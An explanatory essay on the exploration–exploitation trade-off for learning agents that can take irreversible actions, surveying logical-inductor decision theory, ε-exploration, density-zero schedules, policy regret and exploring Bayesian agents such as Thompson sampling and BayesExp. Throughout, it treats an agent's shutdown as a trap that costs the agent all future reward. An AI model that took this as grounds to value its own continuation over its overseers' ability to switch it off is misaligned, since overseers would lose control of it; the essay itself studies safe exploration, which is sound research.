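# Exploration and exploitation for a decision agent that can take irreversible actions, such as shutting itself down

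## Why would an agent take an action it believes is worse?

In decision theory and machine learning, an agent is anything that chooses among actions and prefers some outcomes to others, usually a computer program. When it is unsure what its actions lead to, it can exploit, which means taking the action that currently looks best, or explore, which means taking an action that looks worse in order to learn what it does. When it explores, it gives up the reward it expected from the best-looking action. Much of the theory of learning treats this loss as temporary, because the agent can go back to the better action on the next turn. But some actions can't be undone. An agent that tries every available action will shut itself down if that is one of them, and it will then have no next turn.

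An agent that never explores may not discover that another action is better. Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers every day. The left lever always pays 5. The right lever pays 20 or nothing with equal chance, so it pays 10 on average. The agent doesn't know this and judges each lever by the average of what it has paid so far. It tries each lever once, and the right one happens to pay nothing, so its estimates are 5 and 0. If it only exploits, it will pull the left lever forever and earn an average of 5 a day less than it could, even though it calculated both estimates correctly. More reasoning won't help, because the agent can get the data it lacks only by pulling the right lever again.

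If the right lever had paid 20 on that first day, the agent would have pulled it again, and later payments would have brought the average down towards 10. The agent tends to correct estimates that are too high because it acts on them and sees the results. When an estimate is too low, the agent avoids the action and so doesn't get the evidence that would correct the estimate.

The usual remedy is ε-exploration, which makes the agent take every available action with at least a small probability ε (epsilon). If ε is 0.01, the agent pulls the lever that looks worse on about one day in a hundred. In the long run, its average payoff from the right lever rises above 5, so it switches to pulling that lever on most days and earns about 9.95 a day instead of 5.

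### An agent that predicts its own choice

An embedded agent, unlike one pulling the levers in a bandit problem, is part of the world it reasons about, so its own choice is one more fact it has to predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's survey of the difficulties this causes, illustrates the point with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money, so it should take the ten. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, had already treated the problem for agents that take an action only after proving that it achieves their goal.

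The problem arises when the agent knows its own program well enough to predict what it will do. A common way to rate an action a is by its conditional expected utility, E[U | A = a], which is the utility U that the agent expects given that its action A is a. This relies on conditional probabilities, where P(X | Y) is P(X and Y) divided by P(Y). If the agent is certain that it will take the five, then P(A = 10) is 0 and the calculation for the ten divides by zero. If it is only nearly certain, it can do the division, but the result depends on a very small probability that no experience has tested.

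*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) presents a version of the problem in which the agent learns from experience and still goes wrong. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the algorithm to handle a kind of uncertainty that ordinary probability theory leaves out. A program's output follows from its code, so an ideal reasoner would already know it, but a real reasoner may not have had time to work it out. A logical inductor can therefore assign probabilities to statements about the agent that uses it, such as "This agent outputs 10 on day n."

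The algorithm runs a market. Every statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the statement's probability that day. A theorem prover adds newly proved statements to a list, and betting programs called traders respond to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the plainer account of the algorithm, defines a trader as exploiting the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited, where "possible" means consistent with what the prover has established so far. This sense of "exploit" is unrelated to the exploitation that is contrasted with exploration. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.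 If its prices kept missing a pattern that a fast program could spot, that program could exploit the market by betting on the pattern, so the prices must eventually reflect it. The paper proves that a computable algorithm for this exists, though it is much too slow for practical use.

Traders can also bet on X on condition that Y. To do this, a trader buys one share of "X and Y" and sells p shares of Y, where p is the price of "X and Y" divided by the price of Y. The sale pays for the purchase, so the bet costs nothing to enter. If Y turns out true, the trader gains 1 − p when X is true and loses p when X is false. If Y turns out false, the bet is void because all the shares are worthless.

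Each day, Garrabrant's agent outputs 5 or 10, for a utility of 0.5 or 1. It outputs 5 if the market's estimate of E[U | A = 5] is higher than its estimate of E[U | A = 10], and otherwise outputs 10. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent settles on 5, even though 10 gives more utility.

In that market, one trader starts with most of the wealth. It places conditional bets that keep E[U | A = 5] near 0.5 and E[U | A = 10] near 0, and no other trader can afford to move these estimates much. The agent compares them and outputs 5. The bets conditional on 5 come due, and the trader loses nothing on them because the utility is 0.5, as priced. The bets conditional on 10 are void, so it loses nothing on those either. The next day it has the same wealth and makes the same bets. The agent therefore never takes the 10, and the bets on what the 10 would bring are never settled.

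The estimate for the 10 is badly wrong, yet the market still counts as a logical inductor. A trader that knew the truth about the 10 could not profit from it, because its own conditional bets would be void on the same days. The criterion rules out only errors that some trader can profit from, and no trader can profit from an error about something that never happens. When Garrabrant and colleagues introduced the algorithm, they acknowledged that they had no guarantee its conditional probabilities would be reasonable when the condition had already been proved false, and they noted that decision-making may depend on such cases.

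How much the example shows is debatable, because it is a worst case in which some logical inductor misleads the agent, and not all of them necessarily would. In the comments under Garrabrant's post, SamEisenstat defended the method, arguing that these markets are so hard to analyse precisely that researchers often have to imagine a hostile trader with enough money. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, but called the question difficult. He also granted that a modified inductor would handle this case if it respected propositional logic and gave probability 1 to everything already proved. The example represents decisions in which the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from past instances, which are the decisions where exploration matters.

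### Making the agent try the other action

Garrabrant's first repair is to add exploration to the agent's program. On each day the agent goes down this list and follows the first line that applies:

- if the market gives "A = 5" a probability below ε, take 5;
- if the market gives "A = 10" a probability below ε, take 10;
- if E[U | A = 5] is greater than E[U | A = 10], take 5;
- otherwise take 10.

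Suppose that the agent habitually takes 5. The price of "A = 10" falls as this pattern becomes clear. Once the price drops below ε, the agent takes 10, and every trader that bought the share for less than ε collects a dollar. A market that kept offering such profits would not be a logical inductor, so the price cannot stay below ε forever. The agent therefore continues to take 10 occasionally, on days that the market cannot predict.

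On those days the conditional bets about the 10 are no longer void. The wealthy trader bet on a utility near 0, but the utility is 1, so the trader loses money. After enough such days it can no longer afford to hold the price down, so E[U | A = 10] rises towards 1 and the agent starts to take the 10 because it looks better. According to Garrabrant, the agent converges to taking the 10 on all but a fraction ε of days. With ε at 0.01, the average utility is about 0.995, compared with 0.5 for the agent without exploration.

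It matters that the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* points out that if the agent could tell it was not exploring today, it could apply what it learned on exploring days only to those days and keep its old estimate for ordinary ones.

The agent also has to actually take the action. A commenter under Garrabrant's post, William_S, asked whether one could leave the agent's behaviour alone and add traders whose bets would keep the probability of every action above ε. SamEisenstat answered that the events have to happen sometimes, not just be expected by the market, because otherwise the misleading trader's bets would still be void and it would lose nothing. Demski and Garrabrant give an example of the problem with assigning an action a positive probability but never trying it. An agent always takes the left path. It believes that it might go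 right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but that it would then be insane, with many other bad consequences. The probability of going right is above zero, so E[U | A = right] is well defined, but it is useless for judging the right-hand path. If this is why the agent always goes left, it has made a mistake it cannot discover.

Agents that reason purely by proof have a similar problem, though it is easier to fix. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks for a proof of the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 otherwise. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the 5. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic: if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. If a proof of the agent's statement existed, the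 agent would find it, take the 5 and get 5, so the first half of the statement would be true. The second half would also be true, but only because the agent does not take the 10, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists, and the agent takes the 5.

The chicken rule blocks this argument. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can, it takes that action at once. The name comes from an algorithm in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, whose first step is to "play chicken with the universe". If the proof system proves only true statements, the agent will never find such a proof, because acting on it would make its conclusion false. The agent therefore cannot prove that it will leave the 10 on the table, which the empty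 "if" about the 10 depended on. Garrabrant later warned that the rule may not be enough when the prover does not draw every consequence of what it has proved. Such a prover might fail to prove "I take 5" but still prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which would make the faulty argument possible again.

The chicken rule and ε-exploration both make the agent do the opposite of whatever it is too sure it will do. With the chicken rule, the agent never has to carry out the action the rule holds in reserve, but with ε-exploration it must do so repeatedly, because its estimates improve only when bets are settled.

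### Actions that the agent cannot take back

In the five-and-ten problem a day of exploration costs at most half a unit of utility, and the next morning the agent has the same two bills in front of it. Garrabrant called it the obvious problem with his repair that things may be otherwise: for an agent that makes many different decisions, taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous. (He thought it a larger problem that an action can have different effects when the agent takes it unpredictably than when it takes it by settled choice.)

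An irreversible action permanently puts some outcomes out of the agent's reach. A trap is a situation of permanently low value that no later action can escape. An irreversible action does not always lead to a trap. An agent that strikes its only match has acted irreversibly, but it may be very well off if the fire catches. A robot that drives into a smooth-walled shaft it cannot climb out of is in a trap. Almost every action is irreversible in the strict sense that the time it took is gone, so the danger for an exploring agent lies mainly in the irreversible actions that lead into traps.

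The ε-exploration rule cannot distinguish irreversible actions, such as shutting down, from harmless ones, because it depends only on how likely the agent is to take an action and not on what the action does. In Garrabrant's example, the low estimate for the 10 was false, but a low estimate for shutting down may well be correct. The agent has no experience to test either estimate until it tries the action, and the rule forces it to try in both cases.

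Shutting down differs even from other traps. The robot in the shaft still receives data and rewards, however poor. It can learn that the walls are too smooth to climb and look for the driest corner. An agent that shuts itself down, with nobody to restart it, receives no more data or rewards. An agent is meant to explore at a small loss now so that it can choose better later, but here it gives up all later reward for knowledge it can never use. In terms of the market, the bet about shutting down is finally settled, but the market has stopped running by then. Even if stopping proved better than the agent had estimated, the agent could do nothing with the discovery.

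People face the same difficulty with fatal risks, and mostly get around it by learning from what happened to others. In a comment on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a post on the same material as the later survey, Davidmanheim imagined someone with a report due in the morning who doesn't experiment with staying up all night and then driving to hand it in, because they have heard what happens to exhausted drivers. "If you die, you can't learn from the experience," he wrote. He argued that an AI at first has no such examples to draw on, and can't observe what happened to other systems built almost exactly like it. The argument is strongest for an agent that starts with no knowledge. A system trained on human writing has read about many fatal mistakes, but people made them, so it may still know little about which of its own actions are safe to try.

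In another exchange under the same post, the commenter Gurkenglas suggested that "an inconsequential grain of uncertainty" might be enough to solve the five-and-ten problem. The agent would choose a nonzero probability of taking each bill. Suppose it proves the false-looking claim that the 5 yields 5 and the 10 yields 0. It then puts all but ε of its probability on the 5 and expects 5(1 − ε) = 5 − 5ε, but on average it gets 5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε. These values differ, so the claim no longer makes itself true, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails.

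Garrabrant replied that this was a grain of exploration, since the agent really does take the 10 with some small probability. He added that uncertainty without exploration would be worse, because nothing would justify it. But he said that an agent that keeps exploring forever and cannot be reset will at some point take an irreversible action, such as shutting itself off. The one alternative he saw was for the agent to explore "very very rarely". If it has a source of randomness and can simulate worlds in which that randomness went another way, it can have a probability of 1 − ε of never exploring at all and learn from the simulated worlds in which it did explore.

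## Can an agent keep exploring forever without shutting itself down?

Garrabrant advises exploring very rarely but doesn't say how rarely. Let p(n) be the chance that the agent shuts itself down by exploring at step n, and suppose that it makes an independent random draw at each step. The agent survives step n with probability 1 − p(n), so its chance of surviving through step N is the product of these probabilities for every step up to N.

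If the agent has a constant probability p = 0.001 of shutting itself down at each step, it survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and 10,000 steps with probability about 1 in 22,000. A smaller constant p only delays shutdown. If p is one in a million, the agent has the same 37% chance of surviving a million steps.

The agent could instead explore less and less as time goes on. Suppose that p(n) = 1/n, starting at step 2. The chance of surviving to step N is then

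1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. At step 1,000 this is 0.1%, much worse than with the constant, because the agent begins with a one-in-two risk. After about 9,100 steps the constant becomes the more dangerous choice, but both chances go to zero. It doesn't help much to skip the risky early steps. If the agent starts exploring only at step 1,001, with a probability of 1/1,001, its chance of reaching step N is 1,000/N, which also goes to zero.

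With p(n) = 1/n², again starting from step 2, the agent has a 1/2 chance of running forever. Each factor 1 − 1/n² equals (n − 1)(n + 1)/n², so most of the terms cancel again and leave (N + 1)/(2N), which tends to 1/2. But this agent hardly explores. Even if somebody restarted it after every shutdown, the expected number of times it would try shutting down is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, or about 0.64. If it explores its harmless actions at the same rate, it will try each of them less than once on average, even if it runs forever. That is far too little to correct an unlucky first result, like the zero from the lever that pays 20 half the time.

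### Why no schedule gives both survival and endless trials

Two theorems, the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, give the general rule behind these results. If the probabilities of an infinite sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen.

An agent that follows a rule requiring infinitely many independent trials of every action, including shutdown, will certainly shut itself down, because a single trial of shutdown is enough. Let p(n) be the probability that the agent tries shutdown at step n, and let S be the sum of the p(n) up to step N. Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p) for any p between 0 and 1, the chance of surviving to step N is at most e^(−S). If S grows without limit as N increases, this chance goes to zero. If S stays finite, the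 agent may survive, provided that no single p(n) equals 1, but the rule then produces only finitely many trials of shutdown, because S is also the expected number of trials.

An agent can get around the second lemma by making its draws depend on one another, but it doesn't gain any data by doing so. Suppose it draws one number between 0 and 1 at the start, and from step 2 onwards explores at step n if that number is below 1/n. The chance of exploring at step n is still 1/n, and the sum is still infinite. Yet half the time the number is above 1/2 and the agent never explores. If the number is 0.01, it explores on every step from 2 to 99 and then never again. Whatever the number, the agent makes only finitely many trials. Adjusting the exploration rate to what the agent has seen doesn't help either. Lévy's extension of the lemmas shows that, with probability 1, such an agent explores infinitely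 often exactly when the probabilities it chose along the way add up to infinity.

No real agent runs forever, so a designer might accept a schedule under which shutdown is certain but very late. For example, an agent with ten actions might explore at step n with probability 1/n, choosing evenly among the ten when it does. Its risk of shutdown at that step is then 1/(10n), and it has about a 26% chance of surviving a million steps. But the schedule includes only about 13 explorations in a million steps, little more than one per action. A limited lifetime also doesn't help the agent learn by trial what shutdown does, because an agent with a 99% chance of surviving has only a 1% chance of ever trying it.

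### Exploring on a vanishing share of days

For actions that do no lasting harm, density-zero exploration is a good compromise between exploring at a constant rate and hardly exploring at all. Garrabrant came up with the idea for agents that use logical inductors. The agent explores infinitely often, but on a share of days that shrinks to zero. It must explore enough to bankrupt any wealthy trader that keeps betting against a good action, but so little that it gives up almost no value in the long run.

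If the agent explores with a constant probability ε, the trader goes bankrupt, but the agent never gets any closer to behaving optimally. If the agent instead explores with probability 2^(−n) on day n, its chance of acting optimally approaches 1. But the exploration probabilities 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … add up to only 1, so the trader can expect to lose about one bet in total. If it has enough money to cover that loss, it can keep discouraging the good action.

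Exploring with probability 1/n on day n seems to meet both requirements, because 1/n goes to zero but its sum is infinite. The sum is infinite because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, as is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. It grows slowly, so the agent explores only about 21 times, on average, in the first billion days.

The trader can still get around this schedule by betting only on certain days. Suppose the most important decisions fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores on those days with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to 1. A trader that bets against the good action only on those days therefore has a limited expected loss, and the agent may keep choosing badly on the days that matter most. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a much more general version of the conflict between exploring and surviving in *Curiosity Killed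 or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They also note that an ordinary learning agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may similarly never learn about features of its environment that appear only once every 2^t steps. Exploring somewhat more often doesn't fix this, because some features may be even rarer.

Garrabrant's repair is to require infinite exploration on every infinite set of days that a program can pick out efficiently, which here means in polynomial time. The powers of 2 are one such set, and the set of all days is another. The traders in a logical inductor are themselves efficient programs, so they can't aim at any other kind of set. The agent's exploration probability comes from the following steps:

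- give every efficiently computable set X a positive weight w(X), so that all the weights add up to 1;
- on any given day, find the sets that contain that day;
- if the day is the kth member of X, let X contribute w(X)/k;
- add up the contributions and explore with that probability.

Over the days in any one set X, the agent's exploration probabilities add up to at least w(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite for any positive weight, however small. For example, if the powers of 2 have a weight of 0.01, the agent explores on day 2^100 with a probability of at least 0.0001. Under the plain 1/n schedule, the probability on that day would be less than one in 10^30. The overall exploration rate still goes to zero, because some finite number of sets together hold at least 99.9% of the weight. The contribution from each of these sets shrinks toward zero over time, and all the remaining sets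 together contribute at most 0.001. The same argument works for any percentage below 100.

The "total" is a sum of daily probabilities, so it can exceed 1. Any exploration rate that goes to zero leaves some sparse set of days with little exploration. The repaired schedule leaves such sets too, but no efficient trader can compute them.

*A difficulty with density zero exploration*, a later post on the idea, points out a gap in the obvious proof that a logical-inductor agent will explore infinitely often. The proof uses a trader that sells shares in the statement that the agent explores on a given day. If the agent stopped exploring, those shares would be worthless and the trader would keep the money from its sales. The prices fall like 1/k but their sum is infinite, so the trader's profit would be unlimited, which a logical inductor does not allow. This works if the trader soon learns whether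 the agent explored. If the news takes very long to arrive, the trader builds up unsettled sales on which it might have to pay, and its possible losses have no limit. If it waits for the news before selling again, it sells too seldom to make an unlimited profit. An update to the post closes the gap by adding the assumption that the agent always finds out whether it explored within a delay given by a suitably computable function.

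All of this applies to actions with short-term effects. If an action destroys all value forever, the agent must never take it, which contradicts the requirement of infinite exploration. If the agent applied the repaired schedule to shutdown, its shutdown probabilities would sum to infinity. It would therefore eventually shut itself down with probability 1, although this might take an extremely long time.

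### What a separate score for each round leaves out

Garrabrant's agent receives a utility every day and considers only which action will bring more of it that day. This simplifies the analysis but hides the danger of irreversible actions. Suppose one action gives a utility of 1 today and nothing ever again, and another gives 0.9 every day. The first is better today, but over 100 days it gives a total of 1 and the other gives 90. *Musings on Exploration*, an essay that argues against exploration steps, objects that decision theory based on logical inductors has a separate utility for every round, while a trap can be modelled only with a utility that accumulates over the rounds.

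Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give a precise example of how much a round-by-round measure of success can leave out. They study a repeated game in which a player picks an action each round and an adversary sets the loss, which may depend on all the player's actions so far. Researchers in this field usually measure the player's success by its regret, which compares its loss in each round with what some fixed alternative would have lost in that round after the same history.

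Suppose an adversary sets losses based only on the player's first action. If the player starts with y, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does; otherwise it never loses anything. A player that chooses y first with probability p loses about pT on average over T rounds. Its regret is still zero, because once it has started with y, no other action in any later round would have lost less.

Arora and colleagues propose measuring policy regret instead. This compares the player's total loss with what it would have lost by playing a different sequence from the beginning, taking into account how the adversary would have responded to that sequence. The player in the example has a policy regret of about pT. Since every player must begin with some action, an adversary of this kind exists for every player, and no algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than T. The usual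 measure of regret can also be low when a player plays badly. If the adversary always responds to a certain action by giving every option a loss of 1 in the next round, a player that repeats this action keeps losing, but its regret stays low because the usual measure assigns the same losses to every alternative.

Low policy regret is possible when the adversary has a bounded memory, meaning that the loss depends only on the player's last m actions. The player can repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds and judge it by the average loss over the block. Actions from earlier blocks affect only the first m rounds, which contribute little to the average when blocks are long. With a fixed number of actions to choose from, Arora and colleagues obtain a policy regret that grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero. The method does not cover shutdown,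 because it requires the effects of every mistake to end after m rounds and a shutdown is permanent.

### Testing every hypothesis infinitely often

A more recent theory of rational choice requires the agent to keep testing forever and doesn't count the lasting effects of its actions when scoring it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard of rationality for agents that can't work out every consequence of what they know. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, it picks an option from a finite set, states an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a specific reward for taking it.

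To be rational in this sense, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run, and it must have good evidence against any hypothesis it keeps rejecting. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must follow that hypothesis's recommendations in a series of test rounds, and the rewards in those rounds must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. Each round can add at most 1 to this total, so the agent needs infinitely many tests. It need not test a hypothesis that promises more than its estimate only finitely often.

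Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent around an auction. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward. In round n the ith hypothesis on the list also receives an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so one that has lost all its money can eventually afford another test, but the total handed out per round goes to zero. This is much like exploring with probability 1/n, except that the limited resource is money.

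Suppose that one hypothesis always recommends a certain irreversible action and promises a reward of 1. It is a very simple program, so it is one of the efficiently computable hypotheses the agent has to consider. If the highest rival bid is 0.5 and this hypothesis is third on the list, its allowance of 1/9 + 1/18 + 1/27 + … passes 0.5 after 51 rounds. It then wins the auction and the agent takes the action. If the hypothesis is tenth on the list, this takes more than 10^21 rounds. The delay depends on the hypothesis's place in the list, not on how dangerous the action is. The auction involves no random draws, so the requirement to keep testing is enough to cause the problem even when the agent follows a deterministic rule.

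Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly restrict their aim to "myopically optimal behavior", in which the agent learns to choose whatever gives the highest reward in the present round, regardless of the consequences for later rounds. Later decision problems can depend on earlier choices, so the agent can fall into a trap, but this doesn't count against it. If an action reduces the reward of every option to 0 forever, the agent still fully satisfies the definition of rationality, because its estimates fall to 0 on average and it keeps testing hypotheses that predict higher rewards, all of which fail. One of their theorems guarantees that if some option is known to give at least a certain reward, the agent will come to receive at least that much on average. But the theorem requires that option to be available in every round, and in the trap it isn't. An actual shutdown doesn't fit the theory,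 because the definitions assume that there is always another decision to make.

### Exempting the shutdown action

An agent could explore every action except those it can't undo. *Musings on Exploration* gives examples that nobody would want an agent to try, which are launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards when already near the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits. If a designer knows that a certain command shuts the agent down, the designer can set the probability of exploring that command to zero. Its exploration probabilities then sum to zero, and the agent can explore its other actions forever.

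Engineers already build in safeguards against fatal actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes how a robot helicopter that learns by trial and error might have a built-in routine that spins the propellers to gain height whenever it comes too close to the ground. Very little prior knowledge can be enough to tell which of two options is safer. But for more complex cases, the paper calls hard-coding against every possible failure "unlikely to be feasible". One reason is that flying downwards is harmless at a thousand metres but fatal at two, so a list of forbidden actions has to specify when each one is forbidden. Some disasters also take several steps, only the last of which is irreversible.

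Exempting an action from exploration doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid it, because the agent may still judge it to be the best action. In a logical inductor, a wealthy trader can keep the estimate for an untried action too high as easily as too low. If the estimate for shutdown is too high, the agent shuts itself down while exploiting. To prevent this, the designer has to forbid the action, but that also blocks it when it is the right one. For example, a machine should sometimes switch itself off before it overheats.

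The agent might work out which actions are irreversible, but it has to do so without trying them. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most guarantees for exploring agents rely on ergodicity, the assumption that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other with a suitable policy. This assumption rules out irreversible actions. For environments where it fails, they propose restricting the agent to policies that are guaranteed to be safe. They prove that imposing this restriction in full is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Their method uses a smaller set of safe policies and may miss the best one, but it explored better than classical methods in tests that included simulated Martian terrain.

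Another approach is to train a second policy to return the agent to where it started. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) explains that the estimated value of this reset policy shows when the main policy has done something irreversible, because the value is low in states from which the reset policy is likely to fail. But if the estimate is learned only from failed attempts to return, the agent has to get stuck at least once and needs someone to rescue it. A different method measures how much harder it has become to reach other states than in a baseline, such as what would have happened otherwise. The paper notes that finding this baseline requires counterfactual reasoning, and therefore a known causal model of the world. An agent that has such a model already knows much of what it was supposed to learn by exploring.

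*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of these methods, concludes that an agent can't completely avoid undesirable consequences without some external or prior knowledge of its environment. The exemption can still be useful, because that knowledge can come from somewhere other than the fatal trial. For example, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the agent ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations. *Musings on Exploration* argues that an agent which has learned how the world works will usually find clues about a trap elsewhere. It can learn from modelling and from small tests in uninhabited areas that firing a whole nuclear arsenal is dangerous. A belief about a trap would then cause trouble only if taking the action were the sole way to test it.

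A commenter under the essay answered that an agent can't always count on such clues, and that what counts as a trap depends on how one describes one's uncertainty about the world. Suppose action A leads to heaven with a probability of 70% and to hell with 30%, while action B leads to each with 50%. If the outcome is a matter of pure chance, A is the better choice. But the agent could also describe its situation as a mixture of possible worlds, in each of which the outcome is already fixed, and in some of those worlds A is a trap. A rule against traps would therefore allow A under the first description and might forbid it under the second. The commenter also gave an example in which even testing whether an action is safe could be the irreversible mistake. Perhaps the only way to escape the heat death of the universe is a controlled collapse of the vacuum, and perhaps nobody can be certain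 how that would turn out without high-energy experiments that might themselves set off an uncontrolled collapse.

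## Do more intelligent exploration strategies escape the danger?

The rules described so far make an agent explore at a set rate or in a set order, largely ignoring what it still has to learn. A more intelligent agent could choose its experiments by how much it expects to learn from them. Researchers have designed several such agents and proved that they eventually act well in a very wide range of environments. But Cohen and colleagues prove that, under one assumption about the world, an agent with such a guarantee will either end up destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself.

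### Optimal from wherever the agent is

These are reinforcement learning agents. At each step t, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward r(t), here a number between 0 and 1. It is never reset to the start. The environment is the rule that sets the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The theorems cover every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it correctly labels the number of the current step "prime" or "composite".

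The agent gives less weight to rewards in the distant future. If γ(t) is the weight of step t and Γ(t) is the sum of the weights from step t onwards, the value of the agent's policy at step t is

V(t) = E[γ(t)r(t) + γ(t+1)r(t+1) + …] / Γ(t),

where the expectation takes the agent's history up to that step as given. Dividing by Γ(t) keeps V(t) between 0 and 1. Without it, the value of every policy would shrink to 0 along with the weights, and all policies would look equally good in the end. Let B(t) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history.

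Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards of long-run success. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every one of them,

B(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall goes to zero:

(1/n) × [(B(1) − V(1)) + … + (B(n) − V(n))] → 0 as n → ∞.

A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as the share of its time they take up tends to zero. When chance is involved, both definitions require convergence with probability 1.

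Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its present position, not from the start. If an agent falls into a trap where every action gives 0 reward forever, V(t) and B(t) are both 0, so the agent counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this flaw and think it unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that even an agent that kills itself on its first step, and gets no reward afterwards whatever it does, counts as asymptotically optimal.

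Even so, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent can satisfy the strong definition for all computable environments if the weights γ(t) are computable. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. To be strongly optimal here, a deterministic agent has to stop making long runs of "down" after some step T. But in another environment, a long enough run of "down" after step T makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it receives the same rewards in both environments and stays at 1/2, although it could have had a value of at least 3/4. An agent that explores at random can get around this by letting its probability of exploring go to zero slowly enough that it still explores infinitely often.

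### Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior that gives each environment in the class a positive probability, and it updates these probabilities with each observation. This alone doesn't make it asymptotically optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that such an agent comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, but the result doesn't extend to policies it doesn't follow, so the agent can go on underrating a better one, as it did with the right-hand lever. Three agents add exploration to the Bayesian method in different ways.

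Thompson sampling began as a method for bandit problems. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extend it to an agent that repeats the following steps:

- draw one environment at random, according to the current probabilities;
- act as would be optimal in that environment, for long enough to cover most of the discounted future;
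- update the probabilities and draw again.

The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent draws it again and again and learns the results of acting optimally. If a false environment predicts better results, the agent eventually draws it, acts on it and finds that the prediction was wrong. Leike and colleagues prove that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, so its expected shortfall goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues had left that question open, and Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, changes the description to "in mean".

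An agent that uses Thompson sampling can still shut itself down, even though it tries only what would be best in some environment it considers possible. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.1% to an environment that is exactly like the real one, except that the shutdown command leads to the maximum reward forever. Until the agent tries the command, nothing it observes can count against this environment, so if the real environment is deterministic, the probability can't fall below 0.1%. Each time the agent draws an environment, it has at least a 0.1% chance of picking this one and shutting itself down. Its chance of surviving 1,000 draws is at most about 37%, which is the chance that an agent survives 1,000 steps if it tries shutdown at random with a probability of 0.1% at each step.

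BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter devised and Leike later revised, chooses its experiments by how much they would change its beliefs. It measures this change, called the information gain, by summing w′ × log(w′/w) over all environments, where w and w′ are an environment's probabilities before and after the experiment. If the expected gain from the most informative plan is above a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, BayesExp carries out the plan. Otherwise it exploits. Since the prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, the agent has only a finite amount to learn and explores less and less often. It is weakly asymptotically optimal as long as the number of steps it looks ahead grows more slowly than the time step t.

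Information gain does not depend on whether a discovery is pleasant or fatal. Suppose that BayesExp is 99% sure that shutting down ends all reward, and assigns a 1% chance that it brings the maximum reward forever. Trying it would yield log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits, if reward ends, and log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, if the maximum reward follows. The expected gain is about 0.08 bits. Once the threshold is below that, the agent will shut itself down unless some other plan would teach it more, and it eventually runs out of such plans. In the model, shutdown is an endless series of zero rewards, so the agent is expected to learn the result from the next zero, but an agent that had really shut down would never receive it.

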